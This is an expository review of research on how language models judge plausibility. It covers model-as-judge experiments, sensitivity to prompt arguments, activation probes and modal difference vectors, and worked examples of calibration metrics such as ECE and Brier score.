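The sets of four sentences from *STRIVE*, such as the one that runs from a goalie to a ballerina, require finer distinctions than pairs do. Baghel and colleagues tested whether models could write and grade these sets. Six models wrote sets for 60 verbs, and a judge model checked the results. Because the researchers plan to turn the sentences into pictures, a usable set needed a suitable scene and four people whom a viewer could tell apart, as well as four correctly graded sentences.

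With a plain prompt, 16.7% of GPT-5.1's sets were usable. This rose to 28.3% when the model reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and to 75.0% after up to three rounds of revision with feedback. If only the plausibility grades count, the revisions raised the share of correct sets from 51.7% to 86.7%.

But GPT-5.1 also gave the feedback and the final verdict. When Qwen3-30B judged the sets instead, the usable share of GPT-5.1's sets fell from 51.7% before revision to 41.7% after. The usable share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's sets, which were also revised using GPT-5.1's feedback, rose only slightly, from 51.7% to 56.4%. The revisions may therefore have done more to meet GPT-5.1's standards than to improve the sentences.

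#### Agreement with people

The comparison with human raters does not have this problem. In the eight students' 960 judgements, kappa averaged 0.529 between two students and 0.530 between GPT-5.1 and a student. Of the six models tested as judges, only GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed a statistical test of whether they agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Both passed by small margins, GPT-5.1 only with its reasoning mode on and Sonnet 4.6 only with its off.

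The results differ widely between grades, which the average doesn't show. For each grade, the table shows how many of the 30 sentences GPT-5.1 graded as the writer intended. The last column gives the best result from word probabilities. To get it, the researchers described the scene to Qwen3-30B and ranked the four people by the probability the model gave each of being the person in it.

| Intended grade | Example | GPT-5.1, asked | Word probability |
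|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly plausible | goalie | 28 | 18 |
| Somewhat plausible | referee | 9 | 9 |
| Somewhat implausible | hockey player | 17 | 12 |
| Clearly implausible | ballerina | 28 | 19 |
| All 120 sentences | | 82 (68%) | 58 (48%) |

Even the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, reached 58%, which was better than a larger model from the same family did when its probabilities were used to rank the sentences. The comparison is not quite even, because the judges were given the intended grades and asked whether they were correct, while the ranking used only the fact that each set had one sentence of each grade.

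Baghel and colleagues emphasise the 57% accuracy just below the boundary between plausible and implausible, but GPT-5.1's accuracy just above it was only 30%. Some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable, because the researchers deliberately included sets that had failed the check. On a scale from 1 (clearly plausible) to 4 (clearly implausible), people rated the "somewhat implausible" sentences 2.58 on average, close to the midpoint of 2.5.

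Combining several judges did not help. A majority vote among the six best judge configurations (each a model with reasoning on or off) was right on 48% of the "somewhat implausible" sentences, less than the best configuration alone. Voting corrects errors only when the judges make different ones, and all 11 configurations misjudged the same five sentences.

### Arguments change the answers

A judgement can also change when the question includes an argument, even if the argument contains no new facts about the situation. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 commonsense questions, each with the correct answer and one wrong answer. One question asks where somebody without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is a bedroom. GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. For the bedroom, the argument in favour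 was that it is private and quiet, and the argument against was that many people share one.

People and 17 models rated each answer on the five-point scale from "impossible" to "very likely", producing 3,000 new human ratings and 13,600 model ratings. The table shows the average change from ratings made without any argument, with the two sets of questions weighted equally.

| Argument shown | Answer | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
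|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | Correct | −0.35 | +0.26 | +0.37 |
| For | Wrong | +0.46 | +0.96 | +0.87 |
| Against | Correct | −1.24 | −1.72 | −1.15 |
| Against | Wrong | −0.47 | −0.75 | −0.46 |
| Both | Correct | −0.70 | −0.57 | −0.34 |
| Both | Wrong | −0.06 | +0.21 | +0.26 |

People rated correct answers lower when shown arguments for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that people become suspicious when somebody argues for the obvious. But the human ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. If the new raters avoided the ends of the scale more, ratings would fall for correct answers and rise for wrong ones, as they did here.

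It is safer to compare the arguments for and against an answer, since the researchers collected both sets of human ratings in the new study. Switching between them changed people's ratings by about 0.9 points, the OpenAI models' ratings by 1.7 to 2.0, and the other models' ratings by 1.3 to 1.5, so the models were more easily swayed than people. The OpenAI models may have been especially responsive because a model from the same company wrote the arguments.

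This is a problem for any test in which the prompt hints at the answer. It may also affect reasoning models, which write their own arguments before they answer. A model that starts with reasons why an event could occur may give it too high a rating. Baghel and colleagues required their judges to argue for both a higher and a lower grade, but when Palta and colleagues showed models arguments on both sides, the ratings tended to move towards the middle of the scale.

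### A usable protocol

None of these experiments tested a model released since mid-2026. The newest, by Liu and colleagues, used GPT-5. Researchers who ask a newer model for judgements therefore need to check how much its answers depend on the form of the question.

Researchers should ask the model about sense and likelihood separately, as they should with human raters. They can first tell it to read the sentence literally and choose between "describes something that could be judged likely or unlikely" and "makes no sense". Only sentences given the first answer need a likelihood rating. The test should include sentences about ordinary and impossible events as well as nonsense, to show whether the model chooses "makes no sense" too freely. *STRIVE* offered its human raters a "cannot decide" option, but nobody chose it, probably because all the sentences described understandable events.

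Researchers should ask each question in several wordings, fixed in advance. Song and colleagues used eight. Researchers should report the average and range across wordings, since reporting only the best one would have made tuned Mistral look much more reliable than it was. To use a single wording, they should select it on one set of sentences and test it on another. The prompts should contain no arguments and no hint of the expected answer.

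A test that asks the model to choose between two sentences should present them in both orders. How often the model picks a different sentence when the order is reversed is also worth reporting, because an average preference near zero can mean either that the model rates the sentences as equally plausible or that it always picks the first one.

If token probabilities are not available, researchers should ask each question several times, always in a new conversation. When a model answers "yes" half the time, the standard error of the measured share is about 16 percentage points with 10 samples and 5 points with 100. Repetition reduces only this random variation, so researchers still need to vary the wording. A test with 100 pairs, four wordings, both orders and 10 samples of each combination takes 8,000 questions. Researchers should count ties and answers in the wrong format separately. They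 should also have human raters answer the same questions, so that a confusing question is not mistaken for a gap in the model's knowledge.

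## Reading a judgement from the model's internal activity

A model derives both its sentence probabilities and its answers from its internal activity, which may separate kinds of statement that neither output separates well. Lepori and colleagues looked for such distinctions using modal difference vectors, which are directions in the activity that each separate two of the four categories, such as improbable and impossible. Finding these vectors requires access to the model's internals, so the results below come from open models, none larger than 72 billion parameters.

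### How to build a modal difference vector

The researchers started from the 70 items in *Shades of Zero*, which provide a matched pair of sentences for any two categories. To compare probable and impossible events, they ran a model on a sentence about chilling a drink using ice, and then separately on the version with fire. In each run they recorded one layer's activity at the final full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. This gave them two lists of numbers, which they subtracted. They then averaged the differences over all the pairs:

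v = (1/N) × Σ [ h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻) ]

Here h(x) is the activity at the full stop of sentence x, xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the more and less plausible sentences in pair i, and N is the number of pairs. The subtraction removes much of what the two sentences share, such as their topic. Averaging reduces the influence of individual words like "ice" and "fire".

To classify a new pair, they projected each sentence onto the vector:

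score(x) = h(x) · v

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. The model passes if the more plausible sentence has the higher score.

Real activity consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Pair | Probable | Impossible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilling a drink using ice / fire | (5, 2) | (1, 3) | (4, −1) |
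| Baking a cake inside an oven / a freezer | (6, 5) | (4, 2) | (2, 3) |

The average difference is (3, 1). Suppose a new sentence about washing your hair with shampoo has the activity (2, 4), and the version with a rainbow has (1, 5). Their scores are 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10 and 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8, so the vector ranks them correctly. But the sentence about the freezer scores 14, more than the one about shampoo. As with sentence probability, a method that ranks matched pairs correctly may still rank unmatched sentences wrongly.

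To choose a layer, the researchers split the pairs into five parts, built a vector from four of them and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every part. For each pair of categories, they kept the layer with the best results and rebuilt the vector from all 70 items. They then tested the final vectors on three other collections of sentences that they had not used to choose the layer.

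### What the vectors separate

The study covered 11 models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, three of OLMo 2 and two of Gemma 2. The largest was OLMo 2 13B. The test sentences broke different rules from the original items. Some described biological impossibilities, such as a person born with two wings, and others were animacy violations, such as a laptop buying a teacher.

In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or outperformed sentence probability on every pair of categories in the test sets. They distinguished improbable from impossible events, the hardest pair to separate, with roughly 85% accuracy, according to Brown University. They also worked on the pairs with a related but impossible ending, where sentence probability usually gives the wrong answer.

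Smaller models gave mixed results. Their sentence probabilities separated probable events from inconceivable ones better than the vectors did. Lepori and colleagues conclude that these models have no single direction that covers both abstract nouns in concrete roles and lifeless things in living roles. The threshold of 2 billion parameters is approximate. Four of the six smaller models are versions of the much older GPT-2, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

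The distinctions emerged in the same order as model size, layer depth and training increased. Models first distinguished inconceivable events from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Nonsense may separate early partly because of the types of words it contains. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that classifiers trained on early layers can pick up surface features, such as whether a sentence is negated, instead of truth.

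### Matching people's uncertainty

The vectors also helped predict how much people disagree about a statement. Lepori and colleagues projected each sentence onto three vectors: probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable. They then used the three resulting scores in a logistic regression to predict the share of people who would choose each answer. They predicted the responses to each sentence using a regression fitted to all the others. The table shows some examples for Gemma 2 9B, where people judged whether an event was possible.

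| Someone is about to ... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

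The predictions from sentence probability hardly change between five hours and five years, while those from the vectors fall roughly as people's answers do. Sentence probability was at a disadvantage because it gave the regression one number per sentence, while the vectors gave it three. But the vectors also predicted people's answers better than three random directions or three directions along which ordinary text varies most.

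These predictions come from a regression that the researchers fitted to people's answers, and are not the model's own estimates. The regression converts each sentence's position in the model's internal activity into a probability. Lepori told Brown University that when half of the people called a statement impossible, "the models were assigning roughly 50% probability as well", but it was the regression that assigned those probabilities.

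To find out what the vectors represent, the researchers compared the projections with human ratings of several sets of sentences, including 2,000 short sentences on varied subjects. Projections onto the probable–improbable vector correlated strongly with how likely people thought an event was, and less with the other ratings. Projections onto the improbable–impossible vector correlated with likelihood, ease of imagining, grammaticality and whether the sentence made sense, without clearly matching any one of them.

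The impossible–inconceivable vector correlated mainly with how easy a sentence was to imagine and how much it brought physical objects and places to mind. Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may tell nonsense from impossibility by trying to imagine the event. A simpler explanation is that the vector registers only concreteness. Such a vector would show much the same correlations, because in the items used to build it, the nonsensical endings are abstract, like "yesterday" or "a sigh", while other endings, like "fire" and "a freezer", are concrete. It would also give a low score to "Justice requires patience", which makes sense but is hard to picture.

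The other test sets cannot rule this out because none of them contains both impossible and inconceivable events. The vector for this distinction has therefore been tested only on items like those used to produce it. A stronger test would use nonsense made of concrete words, such as "The teacup married a staircase", and sensible sentences made of abstract words.

### When the activity and the answers disagree

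A model's internal activity may differ between two kinds of text even when its answers do not. De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* with 25 pairs of short stories, 18 of them from a psychology experiment. In the first version of one story, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years and later orders a cheeseburger. The second version is the same except that she has never worried about her diet. A vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger is surprising rather than nonsensical, so "contradictory" describes the first version better than the researchers' term, "incoherent".

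The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activity as its input, to tell the two versions of each story apart, and tested it on stories not used in its training. They also asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7 and to say whether it was coherent at all. The percentages below show how accurately each method separated the two versions.

| Model | Probe at the contradiction | Probe at the end of the story | Model's own answers | Mean rating, consistent / contradictory |
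|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 59% | 6.26 / 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 77% | 6.47 / 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 72% | 6.63 / 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 71% | 6.21 / 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85% | 60% | 52% | 6.17 / 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84% | 63% | 74% | 6.17 / 5.00 |

Four of the six models rated the contradictory stories less than one point lower on average. De Langis and colleagues conclude that the models register contradictions internally but fail to report them reliably, and that reasoning does not close the gap. The Llama results clearly support the claim about reasoning, since the reasoning version did no better than the ordinary one. The reasoning version of Qwen separated the stories by more than a point, while the ordinary 7B model barely separated them, but the two also differ in other ways. Reasoning also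 led to false alarms, as when one model flagged as odd that a character did extra workouts before and after his walks.

Much of the gap in accuracy between the probes and the models' answers depends on where the researchers measured the activity. The probe in the first column was applied at the exact sentence that contains the contradiction, but the models had to judge the whole story after it ended. At the end of the story, the probes were right 70% of the time on average, close to the 67% for the models' own answers and below the 87% at the contradiction. The models had not necessarily lost the information by then, because they can still draw on activity at earlier words, but 87% is not a fair target for their answers.

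A better comparison takes both measurements from the same point. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asked models which of two things causes the other, and compared a probe with the yes-or-no answer from the same run. It reports that models can correctly encode which thing causes the other and still fail to express it.

De Langis and colleagues also tested whether their probes were detecting contradiction or only surprise. They added an explanation to some versions of the stories, for example that a friend had misheard gossip and wrongly believed Mary was a vegetarian, so the cheeseburger was no longer a contradiction. Probes separated contradictory stories from consistent ones with 80% to 92% accuracy, but separated contradictory stories from explained ones with only 41% to 64% accuracy. The researchers infer that the activity may mostly reflect how unexpected an event is.

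Another of their results does not fit this explanation well. If the activity reflected surprise, and the cheeseburger remained surprising in the explained stories, probes should have separated those stories from the consistent ones. The probes' accuracy was only 43% to 54%, about chance. But with so few stories, the probes may not have had enough examples to learn the subtler differences.

### Plausibility, truth or familiarity

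An accurate probe may be tracking something correlated with plausibility, most obviously truth, rather than plausibility itself. Researchers had looked for truth in internal activity before they looked for plausibility. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recorded the activity of Llama 2 models at the end of simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". They subtracted the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction, and Lepori and colleagues later built their vectors in essentially the same way. In the larger models, Marks and Tegmark's directions also separated true from false statements well on other topics.

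Marks and Tegmark then tested whether these directions tracked truth or only how probable the text was. The two often differ in negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gave "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the statement false. Across statements about cities, truth and log probability correlated at 0.85 without "not" and at −0.63 with it. They also trained probes to tell likely from unlikely endings in other text. These probes did worse than chance at separating true from false statements on some sets where truth and probability diverge, so the truth directions must contain something beyond probability.

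Lepori and colleagues did not run a similar test to separate plausibility from truth. Most of their sentences have no known truth value because they describe unnamed people. A suitable test would include false statements that sound right, such as the one that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and true statements that sound wrong, such as the one about the length of a day on Venus.

Results on statements about fiction suggest that a model can represent truth separately from plausibility. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts within stories, such as Frodo carrying the One Ring to Mordor. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. A true and a false statement about a magic ring can be equally implausible, so a probe that separates them must be using something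 other than plausibility. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a signal could arise. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements in text, a model can predict what comes next more accurately by tracking whether the text so far has been true.

#### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe trained only on true and false statements has no category for a statement that is neither. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested such probes on 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements that contained invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Standard two-way probes often labelled these statements true or false with high confidence. A probe with three categories did much better, and the directions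 it found for truth and falsehood were not simple opposites.

This is a reason to train plausibility probes on nonsense as well as on possible and impossible events. But the third signal in these models may not be a signal for nonsense. The statement about Staakess is easy to understand, because a city can be located in a country, but the model has no information about the names. "The city of Lyon is located in Tuesday" uses familiar words but makes no sense, because a city can't be located in a day.

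In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared statements about invented names with statements from familiar fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. They retrained a probe with one group relabelled as true, then counted how many real facts it no longer classified as true. In a second test, they placed 100 such statements in a prompt before a question about a real fact. Across 21 models, the statements about invented names generally disrupted judgements more than the fiction did. In the prompt test, models shown these statements often stopped accepting more than half of the facts they had accepted before. Neither group is true of the real world, so truth alone cannot explain the difference, and familiarity is the most likely reason.

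Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, studied statements closer to nonsense, including "This sentence is false" and a description of a shape that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. A probe on Gemma 3 4B separated such statements from unproblematic ones with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two groups) of 0.79. Classifiers given only the words or the length of a statement stayed near 0.5. The model's own answers scored lower than the probe, at 0.67, partly because it labelled 58 of the 85 statements as paradoxes. The evidence is limited because the statements came from only 17 basic cases and Lee wrote every unproblematic one as a control for a problematic one.

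#### Familiar wording

Wording can affect how clearly a model's internal activity separates true statements from false ones, even when the facts stay the same. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typing errors, changing the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. In ten open models, the less probable the altered text was to the model, the less clearly the activity separated true from false. The researchers retrained their probes on the altered text, so the decline was not just due to probes trained on clean sentences failing on altered ones.

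Nobody knows yet whether modal difference vectors share this weakness. Lepori and colleagues tested them on new kinds of event, but mostly in short, plain English. Researchers could test this directly by rewording each pair, for example changing "the teacher bought the laptop" to "the instructor purchased the computer", and checking whether the vector still ranks the two sentences in the pair correctly.

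### Whether the model uses the direction

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two checks from earlier research. In a control task, researchers give words random labels and measure how well a probe learns them. If it learns them easily, its success on the real labels may come from memorising words. In a removal test, they delete the direction from the model's activity and see whether the model gets worse at the task.

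Lepori and colleagues tested their vectors by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activity while it writes. They gave Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the beginnings of 30 sentences and steered the continuations towards the improbable, the impossible or the inconceivable. The unsteered models assigned the steered text lower and lower probability in that order, as expected if the vectors work. The researchers did not report a test of removing the vectors.

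Some continuations were convincing, such as when Gemma, pushed towards the inconceivable, completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "smile". But when Llama was pushed the same way, it completed "Someone hit the ball with a" with "bat". When pushed towards the impossible, Llama produced "Japanese" and "French" as continuations of a sentence about treating a wound "using a", which look more like broken grammar than impossible events. Lepori and colleagues, who call the result preliminary, compared the steered text only with unsteered text. A strong push in a random direction might also produce surprising text, so a comparison with random vectors of the same length would strengthen the evidence.

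Successful steering also does not show what a direction represents. Marks and Tegmark measured steering on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements as true with the same confidence as it treats true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, their best truth direction scored 0.85 for making false statements register as true and 0.97 for making true statements register as false. A direction built only from likely and unlikely text still scored 0.70 and 0.54, although it was a poor guide to truth. They tested steering on statements about Spanish words, where truth and text probability correlated at 0.95, which may explain why the text-likelihood direction worked so well.

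A direction that classifies statements well can also fail to steer the model. Ying and colleagues found a general truth direction that worked well as a classifier for all their kinds of statement, but steering along it made the model's answers slightly worse. Directions specific to one kind of truth steered the answers more effectively. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Qwen3 14B. Probes could often recover relations between general and specific concepts, but the directions had little effect on the words the model predicted.

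Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a stricter steering test. They shifted the activity just before the end of a statement, once forwards and once backwards along the truth direction, and recorded how the log probabilities of the correct ending and of a random ending changed:

effect = [ change in correct ending (forwards) − change in correct ending (backwards) ] − [ change in random ending (forwards) − change in random ending (backwards) ]

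If steering only disturbs the model and changes both endings equally, the effect is zero. The average standardised effect was 0.44 for the paper's own three-way method and 0.16 for a direction made by subtracting averages, the technique used to make modal difference vectors.

The same design would suit plausibility. A push towards the impossible should make "fire" more likely and "ice" less likely after "Chilling a drink using". It should do the reverse after "Heating a pan using", where "fire" is plausible and "ice" is not. If it made "fire" more likely in both sentences, the vector would be promoting a word instead of changing how the model treats the event.

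## Testing whether a plausibility score is calibrated

Most of the tests described so far check whether a model gives the more plausible of two statements the higher score. A score that passes discriminates well but can still be too high or too low. This matters to anyone who acts on the number, such as an editor who checks only claims that score below 0.9.

A score is calibrated if, for every value s, a share s of the statements with that score hold:

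P(statement holds | score = s) = s

*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist who predicts a 30% chance of pneumonia for each patient in a group. The radiologist is calibrated if 30% of those patients have pneumonia.

A model can rank statements well without being calibrated, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. If 90% of the statements scored 0.9 hold, halving every score keeps the order the same but gives those statements 0.45, which is far too low. A model can also be calibrated without ranking well. If 53% of the statements in a test hold, a model that gives every statement 0.53 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot distinguish any statement from another.

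### What a score of 0.7 can mean

The definition doesn't specify when a statement "holds". Suppose a model gives a score of 0.7 to the statement "A passenger on the morning train is looking at a phone".

| Reference standard | The score is right if ... | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 70% of the statements with this score hold | A label for each of many statements |
| Spread of human answers | 70% of people accept this statement as plausible | Many answers to each statement |
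| Frequency in the world | 70% of passengers on morning trains are looking at a phone | A count, and a rule for which situations to include |

Under the first standard, no single statement can show that the score is wrong. The other two standards apply to a single statement and can require different scores for it. For the statement about staying awake for five days, 0.7 could be right as a frequency but is too low as a forecast of people's answers.

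A model that perfectly matches the spread of human answers can look worse calibrated than one that doesn't when both are tested against the majority answer. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, used a data set in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They built an artificial forecaster that always gives the exact shares of the human answers. Tested against the majority answer, it had a calibration error of 0.25, while a trained RoBERTa model had an error of 0.14. The forecaster's error was high because its top answer always matched the majority, making it 100% accurate, but its average confidence in that answer was about 75%.

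Calibrating a model to one standard can make it less calibrated to another. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated an artificial data set in which annotators agree about two groups of points and split 70 to 30 over a third group. They then applied temperature scaling, which uses a single setting to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, and chose the setting that best fitted the majority labels. The calibration error against those labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the error against the full distribution of annotators' labels rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. Researchers who report that a score is calibrated therefore need to name the standard they used.

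When a model answers in words, a researcher has to decide how to convert them to probabilities. If "likely" is converted to 0.7, the test result depends partly on that choice. Wang and colleagues instead represent each phrase as a distribution over probabilities, because people use each phrase for a range of probabilities, and the range varies from person to person.

### A worked example

Suppose a model scores 100 statements and uses only three values.

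| Score | Statements | Statements that hold | Share that hold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of statements that hold against the score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.9 lies below it and the point for 0.05 lies above it, so the model's scores are too extreme at both ends. Real scores rarely repeat, so researchers usually sort them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and plot the share that hold in each bin against the bin's average score.

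Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the statements:

ECE = Σ (statements in bin / all statements) × | share that hold − mean score |

In the example this is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.08.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each score s and the outcome y, which is 1 if the statement holds and 0 if it does not:

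Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (s − y)²

Of the statements that scored 0.9, the 10 that do not hold contribute 0.81 each and the 30 that hold contribute 0.01 each. The average over all 100 statements is 0.2115.

The log score is the average surprisal of the outcomes. The surprisal is −log₂ s if a statement holds and −log₂ (1 − s) if it does not. Lower values are better for all three measures.

The next table shows the effect of replacing each score with the share of statements with that score that held, so 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.05 becomes 0.15. The last row gives the chance that a randomly chosen statement that held scores higher than a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half.

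| Measure | Original scores | Remapped scores |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.08 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.2115 | 0.2005 |
| Log score, in bits | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ranking | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Remapping removes the calibration error and leaves the ranking unchanged, because the three values are still in the same order.

### What each measure hides

A reliability diagram can look perfect even when the scores are wrong, because errors can cancel within a bin. Suppose half of the statements in the top bin score 0.82 and all of them hold, while the other half score 0.98 and 80% of them hold. The mean score and the share that hold are both 0.9, but the lower-scoring statements hold more often. The diagram also shows a bin of three statements with the same kind of point as a bin of 300, unless the researcher marks the counts or adds error bars, as *Calibrate* (2022) recommends.

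ECE also depends on the bins. With the whole worked example in a single bin, the mean score is 0.57 and the share of statements that hold is 0.53. The error drops from 0.08 to 0.04 because overconfidence at high scores partly cancels underconfidence at low scores. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists seven faults of ECE, including that its value tends to fall as the test gets larger, even if the model's calibration stays the same.

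In the example, even perfectly calibrated scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05 would produce an ECE of about 0.05 on average in a test of this size because of random variation, not far below the observed 0.08. The score of 0.9 is probably too high, since a true rate of 90% would produce 30 or fewer successes out of 40 only about once in 200 tests. The gap at 0.05 could easily be due to chance, because a true rate of 5% would produce three or more successes out of 20 in about 8% of tests.

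The Brier score combines calibration with other things. Lane describes a standard way to separate them:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each score and the share of statements with that score that hold, so lower values are better. Resolution measures how far those shares differ from the overall share. Uncertainty is the Brier score when every statement is given the overall share as its score. For the original scores, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.0110 − 0.0486 + 0.2491 = 0.2115. Remapping reduces reliability to zero and doesn't change the other two terms. A low Brier score may also reflect an easy test. If only 1% of the statements hold, a constant score of 0.01 gets a Brier score of 0.0099 without distinguishing the statements that hold from those that don't.

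The log score can depend almost entirely on one item. If one of the three low-scoring statements that hold had received a score of one in a billion instead of 0.05, the log score for all 100 statements would rise from 0.92 to 1.18 bits, while the Brier score would rise by only 0.001. If it had received a score of exactly zero, the log score would be infinite. This severity is useful when overconfidence is dangerous, but it also lets one wrong label ruin a result.

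All of these measures miss patterns in the errors among statements with the same score. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every answer has a confidence of 0.8 and 80% are correct, but all the wrong answers confuse minutes with hours. The calibration error is zero, yet anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every mistake. The 40 statements with a score of 0.5 could contain a similar pattern. If the 20 that hold all use rare words and the other 20 all use common ones, the score reflects familiarity as well as plausibility. Only separate results for rare and common wording would show this.

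### Turning log probabilities into probabilities

Researchers fit a function that converts a sentence's log probability into the probability that the statement is true, because the two are different quantities. It is better to correct the log probability for sentence length and word frequency first.

Logistic fitting, also known as Platt scaling, uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

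p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

With a = 0.4 and b = 6, raw scores of −10, −15 and −20 become probabilities of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. The researcher chooses a and b to give the best log score on a set of labelled statements.

Isotonic fitting assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower probability. It sorts the statements by score and merges neighbouring groups that are out of order. If four groups of equal size have shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8, the middle two merge and both get 0.35. This method can fit any rising curve, but it creates ties. In *Pinocchio* (2026), a study of confidence estimates for language models, isotonic fitting lowered the ECE from 0.096 to 0.063 but introduced ties, while logistic fitting preserved the ranking.

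In the worked example, the researcher remapped the scores using the outcomes of the same 100 statements, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new statements. A fair test fits the map on some statements and evaluates it on others. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) splits its items into two random halves, fits a map on each half and applies it to the other, so every item is tested but none influences its own score. In matched sets like the ones about chilling a drink, all versions of an item should stay in the same half.

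Fitting a calibration map may not take much data. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics questions and found that isotonic fitting often worked with as few as 50 examples. Plausibility labels are less clear-cut than whether a mathematics answer is correct, so 50 may be too few for plausibility scores.

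#### Why a map may not transfer

A map from raw scores to probabilities can fail on new statements just because a smaller share of them hold. Suppose a raw score is four times as common among statements that hold as among those that do not. If half of the statements used to fit the map hold, the right probability for that score is 0.8, but it drops to 0.17 if only one in 20 of the new statements holds.

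The relation between raw score and plausibility can also change with the kind of implausibility. Kauf and colleagues found that model scores for the two versions of a sentence differed about three times as much when one version violated animacy, as in a laptop buying a teacher, as when two people swapped roles, as in a boy tutoring a nanny instead of a nanny tutoring a boy. A map fitted on animacy violations could place the line between plausible and implausible so low that both tutoring sentences score near 0.9.

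Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether a map fitted on one data set works on another. Ma and colleagues found that a map may transfer in one direction between two data sets but not in the other. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that transferred logistic maps improved results on every pair of data sets tested. They sometimes beat maps fitted on the target data, which happened when the target scores had little consistent error to correct. In *Pinocchio*, about 100 labels from a new subject area restored calibration, but not the ranking accuracy lost by moving to that area. Dey and colleagues explain that a strictly increasing map cannot restore ranking accuracy because it never changes the order of the scores. The safest course is to label a small sample of each kind of statement and check the map on it.

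### Very small probabilities

ECE is barely affected by errors when probabilities are low. In one of Lane's examples, a model gives a probability of 0.001 to events that occur at a rate of 0.01. The model is wrong by a factor of ten, but the gap is only 0.009.

A better measure will not help much if the test has too few cases. If an event has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n cases without the event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for p is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule for n above 30 to surgeons who report operations without complications.

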